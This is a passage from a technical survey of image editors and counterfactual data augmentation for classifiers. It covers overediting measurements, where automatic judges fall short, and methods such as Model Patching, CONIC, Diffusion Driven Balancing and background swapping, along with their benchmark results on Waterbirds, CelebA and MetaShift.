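ΔE_target / (ΔE_target + ΔE_off)

A score of 1 means that only the requested area changed, and 0.5 means that the requested and unrequested areas changed equally. For the facelift, Nano Banana 2.1 had a median score of 0.54, and Seedream 5.0 Pro and both versions of GPT Image 2.6 scored 0.60 to 0.62. In one example, the forehead and the skin around the eyes became smoother. FLUX 3 scored 1.00, but it returned near-copies of the original. On noses, it made the requested change and scored 0.99.

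Users of these services can't modify the denoising steps the way RadEdit does, so Ilyosbekov pasted only the requested area of each result back onto the original photograph, with a soft edge. Across all the edits, this cut the median change in the protected area from 3.14 to 0.04, while the change in the requested area fell only from 6.6 to 6.1. Pasting keeps the protected pixels the same by construction, so the result shows that the method is practical, not that the editors can limit their changes to the requested area. Pasting also doesn't remove unrequested changes inside the pasted area. The study is small, with 15 faces made from eight identities and one output per condition.

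Similar problems appear outside portraits. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) tests edits to designs and found that GPT-Image-2 was the best of 11 editors at matching a requested colour. Among its outputs that matched the colour, 12.5% preserved the rest of the design poorly, and 17.7% failed to confine the change to the right area. Xu and colleagues found that editors also tend to change more of the picture than the task requires when the images are simple shapes.

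Other evaluations are more favourable. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks that require reasoning, such as predicting how a scene will look later. The best, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, solved 56.6%. The paper reports that recent models already preserve the original's appearance well and fail mainly at the reasoning. In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated 12 editors, and GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image were the most reliable at preserving important attributes.

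These results are compatible with the less favourable ones, because a picture can look consistent overall and still differ in places nobody asked to change. The changes Ilyosbekov measured may be visible, though. His median colour difference for the protected area was 3.14, and Xu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that people can see a difference of 2 to 10 on the same measure at a glance.

### Whether automatic judges notice small changes

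Many of these results rely on vision-language models to judge the edits, and these models can miss an obvious overedit. In an example from Nair and colleagues, an editor changed the hair colour when the instruction asked only for a new hairstyle. The result still scored 0.8 out of 1 on a widely used automatic metric meant to penalise overediting.

In their own method, they ask the judge about specific attributes, which makes such changes harder to miss. Across 300 images, Gemini's labels matched those of four people on 79.65% of 2,400 entries, but agreement was much worse for some attributes. When people marked the hair type as "none", for instance because it was only slightly wavy, Gemini's label matched in 2 of 96 cases and was usually a specific hair type in the rest. So in some of the bob-cut edits that seemed to straighten the hair, only Gemini's label may have changed, because the hair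 was never clearly straight or curly.

If Gemini makes the same error before and after an edit, the entry doesn't change, so the error doesn't add to the count. Most errors must be repeated in this way, or the counts would be far higher. But even a few inconsistent errors would matter, because each edit leaves seven headings that should stay the same. If Gemini wrongly changed its answer for 2% of them, it would record 0.14 false overedits per edit, as many as Nano Banana's total on CelebA.

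The automatic judges in the portrait study erred in the other direction on skin tone, reporting more lightening than people did. Their prompt included each person's recorded race, which may have influenced their answers. They also rated the success of edits higher than people did, giving Step1X-Edit an average of 3.90 out of 5 compared with 2.97 from people, so their scores probably understate how often editors barely make the requested change.

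Pérez-García and colleagues used a different automatic check to discard bad edits. It compares the change in a picture with the change in its caption, using a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. They warn that this model may be biased, and that the check's score is not suited to detecting the faults LANCE and DiffEdit introduce.

Counting changed pixels can catch changes that a judge would miss, but it has its own limits. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (2026) measures the share of pixels outside a box around the edit that change by more than a threshold. The measure converts both pictures to greyscale first, so it would miss a green field that turned an equally bright brown. A pixel count also doesn't separate mistakes from consequences of the requested edit, such as light on the wall behind a lamp that the editor was asked to switch on.

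Boxes and masks don't reveal unrequested changes within the edited object. *DLEBench* (2026) has a separate verdict for these changes, "over modification". In one example, an editor correctly turned a red bus yellow but also altered the text on its windows. Finding these changes requires closely comparing the object before and after the edit, either by eye or with a judge that people have checked on the same kind of detail.

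## Training classifiers on images altered by a model that learned from the same biased data

A classifier that has learned "grass means cow" needs more pictures of cows on sand, and the collection has only 25. Someone could generate more, but the generator would learn from the same 1,000 photographs. This leads to a circularity objection with three premises:

- To unlearn the shortcut, the classifier needs pictures that break the link between animal and background.
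- The generator has learned from pictures in which that link holds.
- A generator that fits its training pictures well reproduces the links in them.

If all three are true, the generated pictures mostly repeat the correlation, and the classifier gains little from them. Sauer and Geiger found roughly this with handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training data, but the colours were random in the test data. An ordinary classifier got 35.9% of the test digits right, and adding samples from an ordinary GAN raised this only to 40.7%. On two harder versions of the task, the GAN's samples added half a percentage point or less.

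The third premise holds only if the generator learns only from the pictures. Researchers can also give it background labels, an assumption about how pictures are put together, or parts trained on other data. A diffusion model stopped partway through training also produces some new combinations, but researchers can't choose which ones. Most of the methods below date from 2020 to 2023 and use GANs, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest. But the objection would still apply to a newer generator trained only on the same biased pictures.

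### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Network relies on an assumption about how pictures are put together. One network draws the object's outline as a mask m, which is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Another produces a picture f filled with the object's texture, and a third draws a background b with no object in it. A fixed formula combines them:

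x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

During training, all three networks receive the same class, and the combined picture has to look like an ordinary picture of it. To make a counterfactual image, the researchers give the networks different classes, for example "cow" for shape and texture and "camel" for background.

This works only if no network can produce the features assigned to another. In the digit experiments, the mask has no colour, and a layer in the texture network cuts the output into patches and shuffles them, which prevents that network from drawing a digit. With these restrictions, the method worked without any pretrained parts, even though the training data contained none of the new combinations. The table gives accuracy on test digits with random colours and textures, where guessing would score 10%.

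| Training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and GAN samples | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The method needed additional pretrained models to work on ImageNet photographs. All three networks started from BigGAN, an existing ImageNet generator, and learned to reproduce BigGAN's pictures instead of real photographs. The outline network also used U2-Net, a model trained on 10,553 pictures to pick out the most prominent object. U2-Net also helped train the background network, which was rewarded for making the object less prominent until it disappeared. Because BigGAN had learned from biased data, the information about where an animal ends and its background begins probably came mostly from U2-Net and the blending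 formula.

Sauer and Geiger then trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of real and counterfactual pictures, with separate outputs for shape, texture and background. The shape output had a shape bias of 54.8%, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Averaging the three outputs gave 74.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

They also tested objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class or from random classes. The ordinary network scored 86.2% on matching backgrounds and 78.9% on random ones, a gap of 7.3 points. The new one scored 83.4% and 80.1%, a gap of 3.3 points. The gap shrank by four points, 2.8 because the new network did worse on matching backgrounds and 1.2 because it did better on random ones.

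The separation was imperfect, so the texture for a small bird high in the sky could contain a lot of sky, and a background sometimes kept traces of a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that dividing images into object and background doesn't suit crowded scenes or medical images.

Someone also has to know that shape is the core feature. The method can help identify the core feature if several datasets have correlations of different strengths. On digits, a classifier that used shape scored 85% whether the correlation was 90%, 95% or 100%, while the score of one that used background colour rose from 82% to 90%. The feature with the stable score is the better candidate.

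### Changing the texture and keeping the layout

Kang, Won and colleagues (2023), in *Content Preserving Image Translation with Texture Co-occurrence and Spatial Self-Similarity*, assume that the incidental feature is texture, which includes colour. Their model combines the layout of one picture with the texture of another that has a different label. A discriminator compares small random crops, which rewards the right texture wherever it appears. To preserve the layout, another loss term compares maps of the form

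S = FᵀF

where F holds the features that VGG, a network pretrained on ImageNet, computes for each position. S therefore records how similar every pair of positions is. Two spots on a cow's flank still resemble each other after someone repaints the cow, so repainting changes this map much less than reshaping does.

In the most extreme test, every 5 in the training data was coloured and every 6 was grey, and the test data reversed this. A classifier that relied on colour would get every test digit wrong. The other tests used pale dogs and dark cats, and lung scans in which the use of a contrast agent matched the diagnosis. Scores are F1 percentages averaged over the two classes.

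| Extra training pictures | Fives and sixes | Dogs and cats | Lung scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 67.3 | 48.6 |
| CycleGAN | 23.1 | 89.7 | 59.3 |
| CUT | 6.5 | 86.2 | 52.8 |
| Kang and colleagues' method | 75.2 | 91.8 | 76.5 |

CycleGAN and CUT did badly on the digits because the two sets differed in the digit as well as the colour. They often turned a coloured five into a grey six that was still labelled "five". On the lung scans, CycleGAN sometimes erased or added lesions.

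Their own method also depends on its assumption. Without the layout term, the digit score fell to 63.9, and the outputs had the right texture but often looked like neither digit. With the term, the method could probably turn a meadow into sandy ground, but it might also give the cow a camel's coat, and it couldn't turn a row of trees into dunes.

### Translating between cows on grass and cows on sand

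Another way to keep the model from altering the animal is to train it only between subgroups of the same class, as *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) does with CycleGAN. For the cow pictures, one CycleGAN would translate between the 475 cows on grass and the 25 cows on sand, and a separate one would handle the camels.

This makes the translator change the background. The total variation distance between the two sets' background distributions is now 1, so a translator that matches the target set exactly has to replace every background. Both sets contain only cows, so matching doesn't require turning them into camels. In cow-to-camel translation, matching the target set ruined the pastures, but here it produces the change the researchers want. If the translator also turns a brown cow into a spotted one, the label "cow" is still correct.

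The method needs a background label for every picture and enough exceptions to learn from. Waterbirds has 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land. The translator will also learn any other difference between the subgroups, so if the cows on sand are thinner, it will tend to make cows thinner.

The classifier then receives a translated version of each picture for every subgroup of its class, and training penalises it for giving them different answers:

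L = (1/k) Σ_z KL(f(x̃_z) ‖ m̃)

Here f(x̃_z) is the classifier's predicted probabilities for the version in subgroup z, m̃ is the average of these predictions over all k versions, and KL measures how far each prediction is from that average. Every version in this comparison comes from a generator, so the classifier can't tell them apart by a flaw that all generated pictures share. Another term keeps the prediction for the original picture close to m̃, and the main loss prioritizes the subgroup in each class where the classifier performs worst.

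On Waterbirds, Model Patching raised worst-group accuracy from 72.7% with ordinary training to 89.1%. Training that concentrates on the worst group without new images reached 83.8%. Model Patching lowered accuracy on landbirds against land backgrounds from 98.9% to 90.8%, but raised accuracy over the whole test set from 86.3% to 90.9%.

Translated pictures account for only part of this gain. When Goel and colleagues replaced them with ordinary augmentation, such as rotating pictures, flipping them or cutting pieces out, and kept the rest of the method, worst-group accuracy was still 88.5% at the best setting tested. Combining both kinds of pictures gave 90.6%. Translation made the results more even, as the largest gap between subgroups was 3.1 points, compared with 6.5 for ordinary augmentation.

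They also applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured bandage next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. The method couldn't generate a malignant lesion with a bandage because it had no examples to learn from. It could only train the classifier to treat benign lesions the same with or without a bandage. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 65.6% to 77.5%, and the AUC stayed at 92.5%.

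### Changing the animal and keeping the background

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also uses the exceptions, but to change the core feature. For the cows, its method, CONIC, would train a CycleGAN to translate the 25 camels on grass into pictures that match the 475 cows on grass. Both sets have grass backgrounds, so the training does not reward changing the background. CONIC would then apply the translator to the 475 camels on sand to get cows on sand. The translator's training images contain no sand, so this works only if what it learned on grass carries over to sand.

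CONIC gives the CycleGAN the desired attribute as an extra input and adds contrastive losses, which use two pretrained networks to compare each image with its translation. One comparison adds a penalty if the attribute that should change still looks similar, and the other adds a penalty if the attribute that should stay the same looks different. In a test on hair colour, these losses raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.6%. The losses can help only to the extent that the two networks can tell the attributes apart, which would be difficult if the networks had learned from the same biased images.

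Reddy and colleagues also propose a measure of confounding. It compares how an attribute is distributed when someone observes another attribute and when someone sets that other attribute by intervention. Their causal graph assumes that attributes don't affect each other, so an intervention on one leaves the other unchanged. The measure then reduces to twice the mutual information:

2 · I(A; B) = 2 · E[log(p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)))]

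The score for animal and background in the cow and camel pictures is 0.99 out of a possible 1.39. For ten digits and their colours, the researchers report scores of 0.07 at a correlation of 0.10, 1.24 at 0.50, 3.59 at 0.90 and 4.04 at 0.95, out of a possible 4.61. The score measures confounding only if the causal graph is right. If zookeepers chose the ground to suit the animal, as in the earlier example, the score would still be 0.99, even though animal and background would have no common cause.

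They argue that generating counterfactual images gets harder as confounding increases. But they trained digit classifiers only at a correlation of about 0.95, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as the correlation rises to that level. On digits with coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 43.3% with ordinary training, 47.5% with Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Network and 92.4% with CONIC. The Counterfactual Generative Network had done much better on Sauer and Geiger's own version of the task, but in this version the digits from 0 to 4 were always thin in training, and the network had trouble capturing the shapes of thin digits.

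The hair-colour result is weaker evidence. The researchers added 10,000 generated blond men to the training data and tested the classifier only on blond men, so a classifier that labelled every picture "blond" would have scored 100%.

### Comparing generated pictures with duplicates

The simplest way to use the exceptions, the pictures that don't follow the correlation, is to copy them. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) compared copying with generating new pictures in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, a comparison the CONIC experiments lacked. They duplicated the exceptions until there were as many copies as original pictures. They also trained a conditional diffusion model on the exceptions alone and used it to generate more. The table gives accuracy on test pictures without the correlation.

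| Added to the training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Duplicated exceptions | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| CycleGAN pictures | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
| Counterfactual Generative Network pictures | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 72.9% |
| Diffusion pictures | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

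Duplication beat both older kinds of counterfactual image on every dataset, and in seven of eight cases adding those images was worse than adding nothing. The table leaves out CONIC, whose scores can't simply be added from the earlier paper because ordinary training on the coloured digits reached only 46.4% there.

The diffusion model beat duplication by 2 to 17 points. It largely avoids the second premise of the circularity objection, because it is not trained on the pictures that follow the correlation. But it needs enough exceptions to learn from. The digit data has a few thousand, while there are only 25 pictures of cows on sand. The type of generator matters too, since adding images from a conditional GAN trained on the same exceptions gave worse results than adding none on all four datasets.

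When the data contain many examples that break the correlation, a generator may not be needed. In another test, Reddy and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise smiles, with at least 3,000 faces for each combination of gender and expression. Training only on the part of the data without the correlation gave 88.5% accuracy, slightly more than the 87.4% with diffusion images.

### What happens when the cow is lost

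Suppose a translator makes 450 pictures labeled as cows on sand and 450 labeled as camels on grass, bringing the dataset to 475 pictures of each combination, going by the labels. The new camel pictures are all correct, but 180 of the 450 new cow pictures (40%) no longer contain a cow, even though they are still labeled as cows.

If these 180 pictures show camels, the training set contains 655 pictures of camels on sand, 475 labelled "camel" and 180 labelled "cow". A classifier that fits these proportions exactly gives a camel on sand a 27.5% probability of being a cow, so it still predicts "camel", though with less confidence than if all the labels were right. It also still classifies cows on sand correctly, because all 295 remaining pictures of them have the right label.

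Adding more pictures from the same translator would change the classifier's predictions. Of 1,200 pictures labelled "cow on sand", 480 would show camels. They would outnumber the 475 correctly labelled camels on sand, so the classifier would call every camel on sand a cow. Giving extra weight to rare or difficult groups has the same effect. With the original 450 pictures, weighting those labelled "cow on sand" 2.7 times as heavily as the others would be enough.

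If the 180 pictures show empty sand, the harm comes sooner. Assume that in 20% of the remaining pictures the animal is too small or hidden to see, so they look like empty sand too. That adds 95 camel pictures and brings the cow pictures to 239: 5 real ones, 54 generated ones and the 180 that have lost the animal. The classifier therefore gives all these pictures a 72% probability of "cow" and gets all 95 camels wrong. The probability would have been 50% with a perfect translator and was 5% in the original data, so the translator's errors have reversed the old association between sand and camels.

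*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest that wrong labels can be harmless. The researchers trained one classifier in the ordinary way, then changed each training picture slightly until that classifier favoured a chosen target label. They limited the size of the change and the number of pixels it affected, and favoured results that were probable for the target class. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the target labels and tested it on unaltered pictures with the true labels.

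On Waterbirds, the new classifier's worst-group accuracy was 76.1%, up from 65.0% with ordinary training, while its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.5% compared with 87.6%. Roder and Schweighofer's ordinary network did about as well, so the result isn't exceptional. Sadiku and colleagues don't claim an improvement over ordinary training on a second dataset, in which big dogs are mostly outdoors and small dogs indoors.

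The paper also leaves unclear how many labels were wrong. It defines the target label as different from the true one, but also describes the targets as chosen uniformly at random. With only two classes, random choice would leave about half the labels correct, which would make the result less surprising.

In either case, each change adds something that the first classifier associates with the new label, so these pictures contain some evidence for their labels, unlike the ones that lost the cow. If the targets are random, the original background is also unrelated to the new label. A picture of empty sand labelled "cow" contains no evidence of a cow, and because every such picture shows sand, the errors create a new link between sand and the label.

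## Training classifiers on images altered with masks and outside models

The circularity objection is much weaker when the missing information comes from outside the biased pictures. For the cows and camels, someone could mark where the animal is, name the background as the feature to change, or use a generator trained on other pictures that include many cows on sand. Recent methods combine these sources in different ways.

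### Removing the object or replacing the background

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use a mask in two ways. Let r be 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere, and let x̂ be a filling:

x_removed = (1 − r) · x + r · x̂

x_replaced = r · x + (1 − r) · x̂

x_replaced still shows a cow, so it keeps the label "cow". x_removed shows a pasture without a cow, and training adds the loss −log(1 − p(cow | x_removed)). A classifier that relies only on the grass and assigns x_removed a 95% probability of "cow" incurs a loss of 3.0. If it lowers the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69.

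A masked region can be filled with noise, shuffled pixels or flat grey, or by an inpainting model, which generates content that blends with the surroundings. Chang and colleagues used an inpainting GAN trained on ImageNet. On Waterbirds, they measured accuracy separately for birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on mismatched ones.

| Added to ordinary training | Usual background | Mismatched background |
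|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Bird removed, shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Bird removed, inpainting GAN | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Bird removed (GAN) and background replaced (noise) | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Removing the bird helped most when the filling looked natural. Filling the space with shuffled pixels made the classifier worse, perhaps because it could recognise the scrambled patch without learning anything about the background. But that can't be the whole explanation, since a grey filling, which is also easy to recognise, gave 81.9%.

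### Learning masks from a few hundred pictures

Chang and colleagues needed a mask or box for every picture they altered. Roder and Schweighofer's method, Automated Background Swapping, needs them for only a few hundred. For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours on 287 pictures, marking which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contained the bird. A small network learned from these labels to find the birds in the rest of the training set.

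The method cuts out the bird using a strict threshold on the network's scores, so that the cutout includes little background. It then uses a lenient threshold to choose the area to erase, so that no part of the bird remains. An inpainting GAN fills the hole. During training, the method randomly rotates, resizes and shifts each bird and pastes it onto one of the filled backgrounds.

This method doesn't require background labels, because half of the backgrounds come from pictures of each class. In the cow and camel data, each animal would therefore appear on grass about half the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05). The method also doesn't require exceptions, such as a photograph of a cow on sand, because it can combine a cow from one photograph with sand from another.

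When the training set contained no mismatched birds, ordinary training reached 33.4% accuracy in the worst group, while Roder and Schweighofer's method reached 92.2%. Chang and colleagues' method, which received exact masks for this test, reached 79.1%. Four methods that reweight the existing pictures or align their features scored between 15% and 28%, because they had no mismatched birds to learn from.

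The masks contributed much more to worst-group accuracy than the generator did. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour, instead of generated content, lowered it by only about 2 points. Marking too much of the picture as bird did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply when the mask included only the squares that the bird filled completely. Such a mask leaves parts of the bird in the background, and the inpainting model may use them to draw the bird again.

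### Generating the missing combinations

Diffusion Driven Balancing (*DDB*; Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) keeps the background and replaces the animal. For example, it would turn a cow on grass into a camel on grass.

It starts by teaching Stable Diffusion 2 a new "word" for each class, a technique called textual inversion. Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts only the word's numerical code, until prompts such as "a photo of a [word] bird" help the model denoise 20 to 40 example pictures. These examples come from the rare combinations, such as landbirds over water.

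An ordinary classifier is then used to select the training pictures on which it has the lowest loss, which mostly show the usual combinations of animal and background. LangSAM, a model that finds objects from a text description, marks the animal in each picture. Stable Diffusion repaints only the marked area, prompted with the name of the other class, and the picture's label is changed to that class. After a filter removes failed edits, the classifier trains further on the original and new pictures, with extra weight on the new ones.

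Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 42.2% to 85.8% on CelebA, and from 67.0% to 81.2% on MetaShift. MetaShift's training pictures show cats with beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes, while its test pictures show both animals with shelves.

The Waterbirds result is probably a little high. With 30 examples per word, the method scored 93.0%, but with 10, 20 or 40 it scored between 89.9% and 90.5%. The reported spread of 0.1 points comes from repeating the final training but not the image generation. A later paper by another group lists the same method at 88.4%, with a spread of 1.8 points.

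### Four new backgrounds for every object

The later paper, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026), keeps the bird and generates new surroundings. A detector draws a box around the bird, and a segmentation model turns the box into a mask. FLUX.1-Fill, an inpainting diffusion model, repaints everything outside the mask four times, as an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. The method then pastes the original bird back in. Whoever writes the prompts has to know that water and land are the incidental features, because the prompts determine what varies.

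The classifier's network first learns from pairs of these pictures. If z_u and z_v are its codes for the same bird on two backgrounds, the loss for z_u is

−log [exp(sim(z_u, z_v)/τ) / Σ_n exp(sim(z_u, z_n)/τ)]

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant (0.2 here), and the sum covers all the other pictures in the batch. The loss is low when the network gives the same bird similar codes on a lake and in a forest, and gives other pictures different codes. The network then learns the labels, with training that concentrates on the worst group.

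Compared with ordinary training, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 92.5% on Waterbirds, from 61.3% to 81.7% on MetaShift, and from 74.9% to 87.4% on a set of foxes and wolves. Without the paired step, the Waterbirds figure was 89.6%. The paper lists 91.6% for the same kind of worst-group training on the original photographs alone, so the generated backgrounds may have added nothing until the researchers used them in pairs. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from differently tuned runs.

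### Cues inside the object

A mask separates core features from incidental ones only if all the core features lie inside it and all the incidental ones outside. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method doesn't address incidental features within the object. An animal pasted onto a new background keeps its texture and colour. Similarly, RadEdit's masks couldn't separate attributes that share the same pixels.

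In CelebA, hair colour is the core feature, but most blond people are women with long hair, and a mask of the hair includes its length as well as its colour. An earlier method that recombines parts of real pictures reached 81.9% accuracy in the worst group, against 85.8% for Diffusion Driven Balancing. Yazdan Parast and colleagues attribute the difference to features like this. Diffusion Driven Balancing repaints the hair, and some of the new pictures show short blond hair, which is rare in the data.

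Chang and colleagues suggest a way to reduce a classifier's reliance on colour. If blue is correlated with a class in the training data, one can add blue images that lack the object's shape, labelled as not belonging to the class, and images of the object in random colours. But someone must first discover that the classifier relies on blue.

### Shadows, reflections and cut-out benchmarks

Shadows and reflections cause the opposite problem, because they come from the animal but lie outside its outline. If a mask covers a duck but not its reflection, the reflection may remain in the background after the duck is erased, and the method would then paste a landbird above it.

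Waterbirds can't reveal this problem, since its pasted birds cast no reflections. Cut-and-paste methods also have an advantage on Waterbirds, because they make their training pictures in much the same way as its creators made the test pictures. Chang and colleagues noticed that this advantage would be unfair on ImageNet-9, another benchmark with swapped backgrounds, so they left out the version of their method that built pictures the way the benchmark did.

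Tests on unedited scenes show smaller gains. On wildlife camera photographs, Chang and colleagues' combined method raised the AUC at new camera sites from 70.2% to 72.3%. Penalizing the classifier's sensitivity to pixels outside the animal gave 72.2% without any new images.

Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, a collection of dog pictures generated as whole scenes by a text-to-image model. In the hardest setting, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, while CLIP reached 79.9% without training on these pictures. In one of the easiest settings, their method did no better than ordinary training (88.9% against 89.1%).

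An image can still contain evidence of an object's class after the object is erased. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, erased the objects from ImageNet photographs by inpainting and found that a classifier could still identify some classes, including canoes, snorkels and volleyballs. For canoes, the classifier may have used the surrounding water, or a reflection or paddle that the mask missed.

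They also pasted objects back at different sizes, on either the original background or a random one. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, ResNet-50 was 65.9% accurate on the original backgrounds and 46.6% on random ones. When it filled a sixteenth, the figures were 38.6% and 8.7%. Fatima and colleagues report that existing remedies for spurious correlations help little when size and position vary, so a training set of large, centred objects on new backgrounds may not be enough. They pasted rectangular crops because the automatic masks were too poor for some objects. The crops include some of the original surroundings, so the random backgrounds may have reduced accuracy less than they would have with exact cutouts.

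### Outlines and seams

The shape of an erased area can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole suggests a dog. On ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues therefore erased a rectangular box instead of the object's exact outline.

Visible seams around a pasted object seem to matter less, at least when every class has them. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (*ForAug*, 2025) cut out the objects in ImageNet, filled the holes and pasted the objects onto each other's backgrounds during training. Blurring the edges of the pasted objects raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

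Seams are more dangerous if they appear only in the rare combinations. Suppose someone adds 450 repainted cows on sand and 450 repainted camels on grass to the 1,000 photographs, and each new picture has a faint seam. A classifier could predict the animal usually found on that background when there is no seam, and the other animal when there is one. This rule gets 1,850 of the 1,900 pictures right without using the animal's shape, but ordinary photographs have no seams, so on those the classifier would still be relying on the background.

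Diffusion Driven Balancing makes data of this kind. Its high worst-group accuracy on unaltered test pictures suggests that the classifier mostly didn't learn such a rule. Automated Background Swapping avoids the risk by training only on pasted pictures, so a seam doesn't help the classifier predict the class.

### Objects that grow or come back

A mask controls only where an inpainting model paints, so the model can still extend an object into the background. In *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024) gave such models an object and asked only for a background. The models often extended the object, for example by turning a bench into a bed. With the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2, the object grew by an average of 6% to 12% of the picture's area on five datasets. Adding a network that receives the object's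 outline as a separate input reduced this growth to between 1% and 4%.

Yadav and colleagues paste the original object back into the image. This restores the pixels inside the mask but would not remove an extra wing painted beside the object. Their inpainting model is newer and may make this mistake less often.

A background can also contain a second object. When Nauen and colleagues pasted objects onto photographs that still showed another object, ImageNet accuracy was 43.0%. Erasing the other object first raised it to 68.7%, still below the 79.1% that the same network reached without any pasting. Accuracy rose above that level, to 81.2%, only when the researchers also mixed in unaltered photographs.

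Inpainting can bring back the correlation it is supposed to break. The supplement to *DDB* shows hair masks that also cover the face, so Stable Diffusion has to draw a new face. The word for "not blond" had been learned from pictures of women, and the new faces were still women's. A word for "blond" learned from typical blond people in the collection could have replaced a man's face with a woman's.

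### Filters that share the bias

Diffusion Driven Balancing uses the biased classifier to discard bad pictures. After turning a cow into a camel, it keeps the picture only if the classifier's probability for "cow" is below its average for the cow pictures in the training set. The repainted area must also raise the "camel" score enough, according to a method that estimates each pixel's contribution.

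This filter would select the wrong pictures if the classifier looked only at the background. Such a classifier gives cows on grass a 95% probability of "cow" and cows on sand 5%, for an average of 90.5%. It also gives a flawless camel on grass a 95% probability of "cow", so the filter discards the picture. If Stable Diffusion had painted enough sand into the marked area to change the classifier's answer, the picture could pass both tests.

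Real classifiers also learn something about the animals, and in practice the filter raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA, and from 80.6% to 81.2% on MetaShift. It discarded 38% of the new Waterbirds pictures and 75% of the pictures meant to turn a dog into a cat. In many of the dog pictures, the dog was tiny or missing and the mask had marked something else.

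Nauen and colleagues use classifiers at an earlier stage, to choose between several masks for each picture. Six classifiers trained on the same data score each candidate:

log p(class | cut-out) + log(1 − p(class | background)) + 2 · log(1 − |s − 0.1|)

Here the probabilities are averages over the six classifiers, and s is the size of the cut-out relative to the background. If these classifiers associate grass with cows, a mask that includes some grass improves the first two terms. The size term limits this, and most masks were reasonable, with 91% of their area inside boxes people drew around the objects.

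Yadav and colleagues check only that a detector can still find the object, which is a weak test because they have just pasted the object back in. Their 4,756 Waterbirds training pictures became 23,780, exactly five times as many, so the check rejected none of the altered pictures. A picture with two birds, or with a forest where the prompt asked for a lake, would also pass.

*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, a 2024 paper on gender and skin-tone bias, uses stricter filters that check whether an inpainted picture matches its prompt, contains objects that the prompt didn't mention, or has different colours from the original. The method relies partly on CLIP, which the paper acknowledges may be biased. The paper also reports that its object detector is about as accurate on generated pictures as on real ones, but a detector with the same bias on both would give that result too.

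CLIP would be a risky filter for Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer measured its worst-group accuracy on that dataset at 31.5%, so it might well reject a good picture of a landbird on a lake. On the dog breeds in Spawrious it scored 80% to 92%, which suggests that the bias depends heavily on the categories. A simple precaution is to test the filter first on real photographs of exceptions. If it rejects many of the 25 photographs of cows on sand, it will probably also reject good generated images.

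### Comparison with methods that need no generator

Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare their worst-group accuracy with published results for simpler methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| Extra weight for misclassified pictures | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced photographs | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
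| Parts of real pictures recombined | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

Of these methods, retraining the last layer is the closest to collecting more photographs. It uses a validation set, which for Waterbirds contains 466 landbirds over water and 133 waterbirds over land, about two and a half times as many exceptions as the training set. With this extra data, it matched Diffusion Driven Balancing on Waterbirds and beat it on CelebA. Diffusion Driven Balancing also used the validation set, to choose its settings and as a possible source of examples for its learned words.

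The generator's advantage is clearest on MetaShift, where the test backgrounds are new, but recombining real pictures came within 3 points of its score there. The test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, so that gap is six to eight pictures in the lowest-scoring group. On the foxes and wolves, Yadav and colleagues' method scored 87.4%, and retraining the last layer scored 87.3%.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Yadav and colleagues list 91.6% on Waterbirds for a method that concentrates training on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer got 82.2% from the same method when they used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. That 9-point difference is larger than most gaps between the better methods.

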